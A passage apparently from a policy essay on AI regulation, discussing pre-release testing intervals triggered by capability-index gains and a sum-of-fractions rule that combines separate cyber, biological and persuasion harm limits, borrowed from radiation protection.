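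The developer could continue training the model during the wait. The proposal allows this partly to avoid an overhang and partly because banning it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early to deal with a specific incident.

Domain thresholds could determine which abilities to restrict. If tests showed that a model had passed the policy threshold for cybersecurity but not for biology, the developer would restrict its hacking abilities and leave most biology research unrestricted. An overall capability score is too crude to locate either threshold, but it can show when a new model is much stronger than the last and should be tested. The score could still miss a model that special training had made far more persuasive, so a large gain in any one domain should also trigger testing.

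Scores on Anthropic's version of the index were recently rising by nearly 44 points a year, or about five points every 42 days. If every five points triggered 60 days of testing, the rounds of testing would overlap at that pace. A regulator could require each round to finish before the next model's starts, which would also limit progress to about 30 points a year.

Radiation protection has another way to combine separate limits with an overall one. When a worker takes in several radioactive substances, each with its own limit, the safety officer divides each amount by its limit and adds the fractions. The sum must not exceed 1. An AI version might, for illustration, set limits of $50 billion a year in added cyber damage and 1,000 expected deaths a year from biological attacks. A model that added $30 billion in damage and 600 expected deaths would stay within both limits but fail the overall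 test, because its fractions would add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

This rule prevents a developer from staying just below every separate limit while the total grows. It also lets analysts measure cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in deaths without first agreeing on an exchange rate. But the cyber and biological limits still imply a rate of $50 million of damage per death.

The choice of limits can also give a minor danger too much weight. In the four-domain example, suppose each domain's limit is half the harm it would do once models had passed its threshold. Developers would then have to stop at about level 35, where cybersecurity contributes 0.65 to the sum and persuasion 0.33. With safeguards that prevent 80% of the cyber harm, they could continue to about level 43, but persuasion would then make up almost two-thirds of the sum. Persuasion counts for so much because its limit is only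 5 units, compared with 20 for biology. If every domain had a limit of 50 units instead, the rule would be the same as the cap on total harm.
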